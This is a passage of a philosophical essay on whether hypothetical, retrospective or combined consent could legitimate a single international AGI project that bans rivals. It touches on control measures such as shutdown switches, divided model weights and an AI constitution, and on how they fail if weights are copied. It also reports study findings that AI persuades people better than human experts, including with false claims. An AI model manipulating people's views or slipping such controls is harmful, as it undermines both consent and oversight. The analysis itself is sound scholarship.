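*Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (Fox 2014) answers Dworkin with an account more focused on the individual. It ties obligation to a person's practical identity, roughly her understanding of who she is. If her core principles would lead her to accept a rule, she loses some self-respect by breaking it. Marta, who closes fisheries for a living, might well feel like a hypocrite if she helped a friend evade the ban on building AGI. But on Fox's account she imposes that penalty on herself, so it is hard to see how it could entitle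 the project's inspectors to penalize her too.

### Justified, but not entitled to enforce

Cynthia Stark thinks that Dworkin's objection is sound but that the best contract theories survive it, because they use imagined consent to show that certain principles are justified, not to create obligations. If informed people would accept a principle under fair conditions, actual people have a reason to follow it voluntarily. Showing that they must follow it, or that anyone may force them to, requires a separate argument.

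Stark calls principles that pass this test "legitimate", a word that usually implies permission to use force. She means only that they are justified, and she says explicitly that justification doesn't give the state a right to coerce. A supporter who quotes her as saying that imagined consent makes the project legitimate, and then uses the police to enforce it, has switched from one meaning to the other.

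Stark also replies to the transitivity argument. Critics assume that ideal choosers would pick certain principles because those principles are already just, but Rawls held that principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions, much as the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. On that reading, the justification depends on the choice. This is a good defense of Rawls, but it is harder to use for the AGI project because Stark has in mind abstract principles that many different laws could satisfy. Ideal choosers might easily agree to a principle such as "prevent catastrophe and share the benefits fairly", and both a monopoly and a group of regulated laboratories would claim to carry it out.

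If the project's own charter did pass the test, then on Stark's account the project could tell people in Brazil that they have good reason to respect its safety rules. It could also do whatever an ordinary organization may do without special permission, such as hire engineers, offer inspections and try to persuade governments to join. But it could not shut a laboratory in São Paulo on the ground that Brazilians would have agreed to the ban. It would be a monopoly only if everyone else held back voluntarily or it stayed ahead of them. It is also unclear whether hypothetical agreement would permit the project to expose Brazilians to the risk of its experiments, since that takes away a protection they have never waived.

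The project would need some other basis for enforcement. Rawls relied on a natural duty to support just institutions that "exist and apply to us", but the second condition is a problem for the project. Stark points out that Canada's government can be legitimate without having any claim on an American for military service. A supporter would have to explain why a body set up by nine states applies to Marta when the Canadian army doesn't. The most likely explanation is that AI risk crosses borders. That is a reasonable argument, but it is based on danger and would work equally well without a hypothetical contract.

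Supporters might also borrow an argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. People are born under a state and mostly can't leave, so living under one can't be made voluntary. The closest we can get, he says, is to show that everyone has sufficient reason to accept it. Stark finds even this somewhat misleading, because surgery performed on a patient against her will isn't voluntary, however good her reasons for having it. Nagel's argument is also weaker for an AGI monopoly that doesn't exist yet, because people can be asked about it before it is founded.

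### When refusing is wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, David Estlund (2005) observes that consent theorists treat consent as void if someone obtained it by threats or deceit, but accept every refusal without question. He thinks a refusal can also be void, if it was wrong to refuse. The person who refused is then under authority just as if she had agreed, which Estlund calls normative consent.

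Estlund's example is a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger named Joe that she needs him to do as she says. Joe refuses. If authority always requires consent, he has escaped hers by behaving badly, which seems absurd. Estlund also wants to show that Joe owes her obedience and not just help. Suppose she sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks that finding water should come first. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should fetch the bandages, because she is in charge.

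Wrongful refusals are not always void. A man who has often borrowed his friend's car may be wrong to refuse to lend his own, but his friend still isn't allowed to take it. A refusal of sex is always effective, whatever was promised before. But a roommate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses her say. Estlund admits that he has no general rule for telling these cases apart. He notes that when a refusal of authority is void, the refuser only has a duty to obey, and nobody gains permission to interfere with their body or property.

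Whether Marta is like Joe depends on what else is available. Joe has one trained person in front of him and no time to find another. If there were three trained attendants with three workable plans, and one of them announced that nobody may help the other two, Joe would do nothing wrong by declining her offer and carrying stretchers for one of the others. Likewise, while regulated developers or a negotiated delay remain serious options, Marta can refuse the monopoly and support one of them instead. She would be wrong to refuse if she had no alternative to propose and didn't care who got hurt.

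The case would change if a delay had collapsed, several laboratories were about to release systems they couldn't control, and only the project could stop them. Refusing to follow its safety orders might then be as bad as Joe's refusal. This is a supporter's best use of Estlund's argument, and it would give the project real authority. But the attendant's authority covers the wreck and ends when the ambulances arrive. It doesn't let her decide how the passengers should live afterwards, and a passenger could refuse her that power without acting wrongly.

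The exception for high stakes is also important here. Joe should accept the attendant's mistake about the bandages because it probably won't do much harm, but a mistaken order from an AGI project could be the worst mistake anyone ever makes. So the duty to obey a body even when it is wrong, which Estlund says distinguishes authority from mere leadership, is weakest for the project's most important decisions.

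### Sreenivasan's objection

Gopal Sreenivasan replied to Estlund in a 2009 article, "Oh, But You Should Have", which Enoch cites as an instance of the transitivity argument. The objection is that whatever makes it wrong for Joe to refuse consent already explains why he must do as the attendant says. People are bleeding, and she knows how to help them. Adding that his refusal is therefore void, and that this puts him under her authority, explains nothing more. Enoch thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to this objection because it starts from what Joe ought to do, and so from the reasons he ought to do it.

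Estlund answers that a reason to accept someone's authority need not be a reason why they already have it. If I give you a lift and ask you to follow my instructions about looking after the car, refusing would be rude, perhaps rude enough to be wrong. The rudeness gives you a reason to accept my authority, but nobody thinks it put me in charge before I asked. He concedes that there could always be some other basis for authority, but says critics have the burden of proving it.

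I think Sreenivasan's side has the stronger argument about most of what an AGI project would order. If a laboratory is about to release something that could kill millions, its engineers must stop because of those millions, and would have to stop even if no project existed. Normative consent makes a difference only when the project orders something that the facts alone don't require, such as abandoning an experiment that is actually harmless. Estlund could say that the engineers must still obey, because it would have been wrong to deny the project the power to make such mistakes. But someone who prefers a different arrangement would dispute that denying it this power was wrong.

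Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that consent theories can't claim enough of consent's virtues to justify political obligation. Nicolas Frank objects that combining the strengths of different moral theories has no benefit if it also combines their weaknesses. A supporter of a single AGI project would have to prove that everyone has a duty to accept it, and even then would not have anyone's actual agreement.

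Nor would he have permission to use force. Estlund treats that as a separate question with its own demanding test, which he describes in *Reply to Commentators* (2009), responding to Enoch and others. A political justification must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He uses "qualified" much as Rawls used "reasonable". The people in power may be right, Estlund says, "but what makes them boss?" If some of the informed people who think a monopoly isn't necessary have a qualified point of view, the project can't justify force against them by assuming they are mistaken.

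### No time to ask

Supporters of a single project may say that if a dangerous system is months away, somebody has to act without waiting for consent, and people will understand later. Enoch describes a case that seems to support them. You are about to step onto a bridge that you don't know is unstable. I can't warn you, because we don't share a language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, so I grab you. You object and struggle, but I may still be right to hold on, because you would have changed your plans if you had known the bridge was unstable.

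The bridge case shows that what someone would have wanted can sometimes matter even against an actual protest. It matters there because you are missing one fact and nobody doubts what you would do if you knew it. But not everyone who rejects the project is missing a fact. A Brazilian scientist who has read the same papers as the project's founders may disagree with them about the danger.

Enoch based the example loosely on one from Mill's *On Liberty*, where Mill added a restriction. If the danger is certain, a bystander may seize the man, because he surely doesn't want to fall into the river. If it is only a risk, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mill was talking about someone who endangers only himself, so his restriction doesn't protect a laboratory that endangers the world. Others may stop the laboratory to protect themselves, but that justification doesn't depend on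 supposing that the laboratory agreed.

The bridge example also doesn't go far enough to justify building AGI. Holding someone back until the interpreter comes is like halting dangerous work until people can decide what to do. Building AGI is more like carrying him across a different bridge that you think is safer. A supporter could reply that halts don't last and that waiting is dangerous too. That may be true, but it is the disputed part of the case, and the bridge example doesn't settle it.

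Asking people whether they consent could take years. India held its last general election in six weeks, but organizing a vote in countries with no reliable electoral roll, or with a hostile government, would take far longer. Building data centers and negotiating a treaty also take a long time, though, and the founders could start asking on the day they started planning. If they spent three years on the treaty and then announced that there was no time to consult anyone, they would be partly responsible for the shortage of time.

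Emergencies happen, and constitutions provide for them. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in a crisis, normally for no more than six months. This worked for centuries but broke down when generals backed by armies took the office without a real limit, as Caesar did when he became dictator for life in 44 BC. An AGI project that took emergency control would need a limit that outsiders could enforce, because its reason for acting without consent would no longer hold once it could ask for consent. Later approval might then count for something, provided people could still refuse.

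### Those who can't be asked

Hypothetical consent fits best for people who can't answer. These include unconscious patients and, in far greater numbers, small children and people who will be born after the project begins. They have made no decision that others could override, and somebody has to act with them in mind. Asking what they would accept is at least a way to do that.

Even here the comparison with the patient is imperfect. She has a history and convictions that her family can report. Newborns and people who will be born in 2150 have no deep commitments yet, so Enoch's argument about non-alienation doesn't apply to them. When we say that they would agree, we mostly mean that the project would be good for them. Future people might also approve of the project only because its systems had educated them, so their predicted approval would be poor evidence that founding it was right.

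Those who decide for children normally act as trustees. Parents may have a daughter vaccinated, because it protects her and leaves her free to live as she likes. They may not promise her in marriage, even to an excellent man whom she would probably have chosen. By the same reasoning, founders could perhaps act on behalf of future people to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave them no choices at all. A permanent board would be much harder to justify on their behalf, because they will be able to make their own political choices when they grow up.

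The category is also smaller than it looks, because many of the people too young to take part in the imagined world vote were teenagers. Skelton, Forsberg and Black note in *Overriding Adolescent Refusals of Treatment* that under the law of England and Wales, adolescents who are capable of making decisions can consent to medical treatment. A sixteen-year-old who can agree to an operation can presumably also express a view on AGI.

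### Those whom nobody asked

Adults are different, because somebody could ask nearly all of them. If the founders don't, they are like a surgeon who speaks to a patient without mentioning an operation, performs it an hour later while she is sedated, and explains that she would have agreed.

He is guessing whether Marta would agree when he could have asked her, which is the surest way to find out. People have a strong tendency to think that anyone sensible would agree with them, and the founders of a project worth trillions of dollars would have a stronger incentive than most to think so.

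He would wrong her even if he guessed right. In a footnote, Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even though you know he would say yes, you shouldn't take it, because he also cares about being asked. It does seem fine to touch a sleeping passenger on the arm when the train reaches its last stop, but very little is at stake there, and he can tell you to leave him alone as soon as he wakes.

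If Estlund's theory applied, it would make all this irrelevant. He imagines a woman, Jodi, who would have been wrong to refuse some authority but never got the chance. He argues that if her refusal would have been void, offering her the choice would have made no difference, so she is bound without it. This is right, but it depends on first showing that refusal would be wrong. Whether it would be wrong to refuse a single AGI project is heavily disputed, and the founders would be judging people's refusal after deciding not to ask them.

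People whose governments won't let them answer are a harder case. If China kept its citizens out of a world vote, the project could fairly say that it had tried to ask them. Guessing their answers would then be more excusable, much as a doctor may have to guess what a patient wants when a jailer won't let the patient speak. But the project would still have to replace its guesses with real answers if it got the chance, and it could not treat the government's opinion as the citizens' own.

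### Those who said no

The argument from hypothetical consent is weakest for people who have been asked and have refused. Imagined consent can stand in for an answer that an infant is unable to give, or one that an adult could have given but was never asked for. People who refused have already answered, and the supporter proposes to set that answer aside in favor of one they would have given in different circumstances.

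Sometimes there is a case for doing so. A voter might refuse because a rumor has convinced her that the project will confiscate her house. She resembles the stranger at the bridge, and the remedy is to tell her the truth and ask again. If she still refuses, the comparison no longer holds. Another voter might refuse because of a fear of computers that he himself considers silly, like the patient who fears needles. But Enoch is unsure whether doctors may treat that patient while he is awake and protesting, and a government that sorted its opponents' objections into deep convictions and mere phobias would be frightening. Enoch suggests that we may not want states to diagnose their citizens' commitments.

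Some people are wrong to refuse, such as a developer who rejects every safety rule because he hopes to get rich before anything goes badly. Others may stop him because he endangers them, which he would do whether or not he had once signed an agreement. Marta's refusal is different. She has read the charter, listened to the experts and voted for a delay. A supporter can tell her that she would have chosen differently if she hadn't known that she was Marta. She can reply that he asked for her actual choice, which she made knowing who she was.

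## Repairing missing consent: limited mandates, later approval and combined grounds

A supporter of the project who takes Marta's refusal seriously still has three options. He could limit the project to one task and set an end date, so that he is asking her to consent to less. He could ask her again in ten years, when she can see what the project has done. Or he could accept that no one kind of consent covers everybody, and rely on treaties for some people, consent implied by conduct for others, and hypothetical agreement for the rest.

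### A task and an end date

Marta might accept a project that builds AGI, stops others from building it, gives Chile no other orders and closes in 2036. A smaller mandate is easier to understand and leaves less room for orders she never had in mind.

The task has to be narrow enough for outsiders to notice when the project goes beyond it. Intelsat existed to run a satellite network, so anyone could have seen that it was exceeding its mandate if it had started setting wheat tariffs. The project in Forethought's plan would develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and prevent destructive or destabilizing uses of it, which is broad enough that a determined board could use it to justify even wheat tariffs.

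The plan includes a time limit of sorts. The draft treaty's preamble describes the whole treaty as an interim arrangement, which the parties must replace with definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2031, they would have until 2036.

But this is a promise to negotiate, and Forethought specifies no penalty for missing the deadline. If the founders treated the new arrangements as amendments to the treaty, adopting them would require two thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52%, could then block any version it disliked and continue under the old terms, which favor it more than anyone else.

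The five-year period also starts late. Forethought counts a system as AGI only when it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, and a committee would decide if there were any doubt. A project could become stronger than any government while people still did a few jobs more cheaply, and the committee might come under pressure to keep finding such jobs. The 2045 date limits how long that could continue. Even so, an intelligence explosion could easily finish within five years of AGI, leaving everyone else to negotiate with an organization they could no longer resist.

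### Why Intelsat's members got their new terms

Supporters can answer that Forethought copied the clause from Intelsat, which honored it. Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 required the United States to convene talks on definitive agreements. According to Forethought, the talks opened in February 1969 and stalled over rival proposals until Japan and Australia suggested a compromise. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed.

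The United States lost much of its control. The interim agreements had guaranteed it at least 50.5% of the votes, but the new ones capped its share at 40%, however much it used the system. COMSAT also had to hand over management of the satellites by 1979. Poorer countries gained an assembly in which each country had one vote, although a board based on shares ran the daily business. Members also got a procedure for setting up regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

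Washington made concessions because it had already got most of what it wanted. It had wanted to have a network quickly and to make the early decisions, above all which type of satellite to use. It cared less about influence after that. Everyone at the 1964 talks also expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted poor terms partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later, and the Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible for the same reason.

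With AGI, the leader might expect its advantage to grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is increasing. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive advantage. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will keep a promise to share power when it expects to need the others, but it is little guide to what a country would do if it expected to need them less every year.

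### Making the promise hold

Making expiry the default would improve the treaty. Britain's income tax lapses every April unless Parliament renews it, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. The treaty could end the ban on rivals and shut down the data centers on a fixed date unless the members, and perhaps non-member countries, vote to continue. A stalemate would then end the project's mandate instead of prolonging it, as it would under the present draft.

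Congress can rely on its rule because soldiers need pay. A project that had automated most of the economy would not need anyone to vote it money, so its expiry date would have to be physically enforceable. Forethought's shutdown switches and divided model weights would make it so, but the nine founding countries would hold them, and the interim terms favor those countries. Some switches and parts of the weights would have to go to countries that expect to gain from new terms, such as India or Nigeria. Even then, the safeguard would work only as long as nobody in the project could copy the weights, build a data center without a switch, or threaten the people who held the switches.

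The founders could also build the limit into the AI. Forethought suggests that the AI's constitution should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. The constitution could also require the AI to refuse the board's orders once the mandate had lapsed. If developers can align AI reliably, this may be the strongest safeguard, since the board would lose its AI workforce when its mandate ended. But under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote could change the AI's constitution the day before the mandate lapsed. The founders could make this provision unamendable, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it.

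The most dependable course would be to settle the final terms before the project has AGI, while the United States still needs Dutch machines and Korean chips. That would give up some of the speed that interim agreements are meant to provide.

If the project closes on time, as promised, a Ghanaian who never agreed to it will have lived under its ban for a few years instead of the rest of his life. That is a much smaller imposition and may be easier to justify, but he still hasn't consented to it.

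### Asking afterwards

Britain joined the European Community in 1973 without a referendum. In 1975 the government asked voters whether they wanted to stay, and 67% said yes. By then they had two years' experience of membership. Supporters of an AGI project could likewise hold a vote ten years after it began, when people knew whether it had cured diseases or spied on them. This is a considerable advantage, because ignorance is one of the main obstacles to consent beforehand.

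A yes vote in 2040 could not turn the project's rule in 2035 into rule by consent. Consent gives someone permission to act, so he needs it when he acts. If a surgeon removes an appendix without asking, the patient may be grateful afterwards. She can forgive him and decide not to sue, but he still had no permission when he operated. If her gratitude could supply that permission, whether he wronged her during the operation would depend on how she felt the following week.

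Lawyers may object that the law of agency lets later approval authorize an earlier act. If an agent buys a house for a client without her authority, she can ratify the purchase, and the law will generally treat it as authorized from the start. This is a sensible way to decide who owns the house and who owes the money, but it doesn't mean that the agent had her permission when he bought it. The client also has to know the important facts and be able to refuse, and her approval doesn't cover purchases that the agent made for other clients.

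A vote on the results would also take place only if the results were tolerable. If the project caused extinction, no one would be left to vote. If it killed a million people and then succeeded, the survivors could forgive those who ran it for endangering them, but could not forgive them on behalf of the dead. A drunk driver who gets children home safely has still endangered them, even if their parents thank him because they don't know he was drunk.

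People who later vote to approve the project, knowing the terms and free to refuse, give express consent to its rule over them from then on. They can also waive their own claims to compensation. Those who vote no have not consented.

All of this depends on whether voters could really say no. British voters could, and in 2016 they voted to leave the European Union. In December 1799, a few weeks after seizing power, Napoleon Bonaparte put a new constitution into force while the French were still voting on it. The official result was about three million votes to 1,562, but his brother Lucien, the interior minister, had roughly doubled the number in favor. Even an honest count would have meant little, because Napoleon was already ruling under the constitution and voters had to record their choice in an open register. A project that ran the world's hospitals and power stations could likewise count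 every vote correctly and still leave people with no safe way to reject it.

### Approval that power has produced

Even if the vote is secret and the count is honest, the project may have shaped the opinions that people bring to the ballot box. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed what he called the critical theory principle for such cases. As Aytac (2022) describes it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of a justification for power should not come from the same coercive power being justified. Williams remarked, in a passage that appears in *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015), that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise".

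Governments can pass Williams's own test, although the principle may seem to condemn them all. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he asks whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. French children, for example, learn to value the Republic in schools that the Republic runs. Most French adults know this and have read plenty of critics, yet they still approve of the Republic. Newey notes in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams also asks whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force.

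Nobody can answer such questions with certainty. Aytac also argues that the principle is in tension with the rest of Williams's political theory, which tries to draw its standards from political life itself. But one can use the principle without accepting all of Williams's theory. Anyone who cites approval as evidence needs some assurance that the project didn't produce that approval.

Power can also produce approval without propaganda, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. In the standard example, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes this fox from one that only makes the best of things, walking away but still believing the grapes are sweet.

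Marta could be in either position ten years into the project. She might still want Chile to have a vote, but prefer helping to draft the project's fishing rules to having no influence. Enoch would say she has consented to helping rather than staying out, but not to having only those two options. Or she might have persuaded herself that a vote was never worth having. If she came to believe this because the project had wrongly deprived her of one, Enoch thinks her preference is not fully her own, and consent based on it may lack full force.

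Injustice doesn't taint every preference it causes. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who keeps him for years in a room with a piano. If Enoch learns to love playing it, there is nothing wrong with that love. The doubtful cases are those in which someone comes to accept an injustice because she has lived under it.

Enoch's argument works only if the project wronged Marta, which a supporter may dispute. A critic would therefore have to establish the wrong on other grounds. But Enoch adds in a footnote that the wrong still matters even if something more important outweighed it. So even if the founders had to override people to prevent extinction, the approval that followed could be defective.

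Such defects are not always permanent. Enoch thinks people can make an adapted preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps once they understand how they acquired it. He also warns that disregarding someone's choice can violate her personal sovereignty even when her preferences are not fully autonomous. So the project could not use his argument to dismiss people who voted no. Discounting a doubtful yes only denies the project a permission it wanted, but discounting a no would give it power over someone who had refused.

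### Evidence that AI can produce approval

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI changes people's minds. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

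The AI systems shifted opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had each spent about eight hours preparing. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

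Coaching the debaters to face the AI that had beaten them made no clear difference. They did as well as the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. This restriction reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the comparison group, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behavior, such as signing petitions. Effects on behavior are more relevant to consent, because people normally consent by doing something, such as signing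 a form.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about ordinary policies, and people may hold firmer views about who should rule them.

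A project could win a vote without having a lasting effect on opinion, since people vote on a particular day. Suppose 45% of voters favor the project and 55% oppose it. If one opponent in ten changed sides in the last week of the campaign, the project would win with 50.5%.

A voter who hears a good argument and changes her mind has consented as fully as anyone else. But a project with very persuasive AI might win a vote whether or not its arguments were good, so its victory would be poor evidence that they were. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. At present, campaigners who dislike one company's choices can try another company's model. Under a monopoly, the only supplier of the most capable systems would be the organization voters were being asked to approve. A chatbot doesn't coerce anyone,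 but Williams's principle would still be relevant, because the project would be the only supplier because of its coercive ban on rivals.

It might help if the project kept its systems out of the campaign or gave its opponents equal use of them. The project could also be required to win two votes a year apart, with no AI campaigning in between, so that much of the effect of any earlier persuasion would have time to fade. Nobody yet knows whether a year would be long enough for people who had talked to the same AI every day for years.

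### Different grounds for different people

The last repair is to combine the kinds of consent. A supporter might say that the member states have ratified the treaty, users accepted a clear notice when they logged in, and everyone else would agree behind a veil of ignorance. The supporter would conclude that the project rules the whole world by consent.

The philosopher Nicole Hassoun drew on several kinds of consent in *Globalization and Global Justice* (2012), though for a very different purpose. She argues that coercive institutions are legitimate only if the people under them can freely consent or object to their rules. People can't do that without food, water and usually some education and health care. Many international institutions are coercive, so they must make sure the people under them have these things.

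Stone (2015), in *Social Contract Theory in the Global Context*, replies that Hassoun never settles what consent is. Sometimes she means that people have actually agreed, sometimes that they have democratic rights to take part and dissent, and sometimes that reasonable people would agree. Hassoun thinks her conclusion follows on any of these views, but Stone says she is making "not one argument, but three". Stone illustrates this with a joke from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: if Lucy thinks Rock Hudson is to die for and Desi thinks rock music is, they don't really agree about anything. The three conceptions can also conflict. People could actually agree to live in a police state that allowed no dissent, although they would reject it in a fair original position.

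The supporter's argument has the same fault. In his premises, "consent" refers to a government's signature, then to a user's click, then to a choice that nobody has made. His conclusion sounds as if eight billion people have each said yes. A landlord would make the same mistake if he announced that all his tenants had agreed to a new lease when one had signed it, another had kept quiet, and he felt sure that the third would like the terms.

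The supporter's good reply is that he doesn't need the same ground for everyone. Hospitals treat some patients because they signed a form, others because their parents signed it, and unconscious ones because they would probably want to live. We accept this mix because each patient has a ground that suits her situation. The supporter can argue that a project could likewise rule different people on different grounds.

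Combining grounds of consent could work in principle, but the supporter's argument breaks the rules that the hospital follows. The hospital doesn't treat a conscious adult based on what she would have said, least of all after she has refused. If the supporter may switch grounds whenever someone says no, nobody can refuse. If Marta votes against the project, he cites Chile's ratification. If Chile withdraws, he cites her use of a translation tool. If she stops using it, he tells her that she would have agreed behind the veil of ignorance.

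The grounds also justify different things. Ratification commits only the state, a login notice covers only reasonable terms of service, and imagined agreement at most guides trustees. Combining them doesn't create a general right to be obeyed.

### Who is still left out

A generous count starts with the 25% of humanity who voted yes in the imagined world vote. It adds the 30% who are too young to vote, if trustees can properly act for them, at least to protect them from extinction. That leaves 45%, or about 3.6 billion adults. Some of those who didn't vote may have accepted particular services, but not the ban or the risk. No combination of grounds can turn the refusal of the 1.34 billion who voted no into consent.

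Without a world vote, many more people haven't given valid consent. They include adults in countries that never joined and adults in member states whose governments didn't ask them. They also include users who weren't notified or couldn't manage without the service, and people whose governments prevented them from answering.

| Repair | Defect it addresses | What is left | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
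| Narrow task | People can't tell what they are agreeing to | People who reject even the narrow task, and everyone exposed to the risk without agreeing to it | The board acts outside the task and gets approval afterwards |
| Fixed term | People would have no way to end the project's rule | People who never agreed to the project's rule during the term | The deadline passes and the interim terms continue |
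| Later approval | Nobody knew the results beforehand | The period before the vote, people who died during it, and those who vote no | Nobody can explain what would happen if the project lost, or support falls once people learn how the project won it |
| Combined grounds | No single kind of consent covers everyone | Adults who refused or whom nobody asked, and any general duty to obey | Supporters switch to another ground each time someone refuses |
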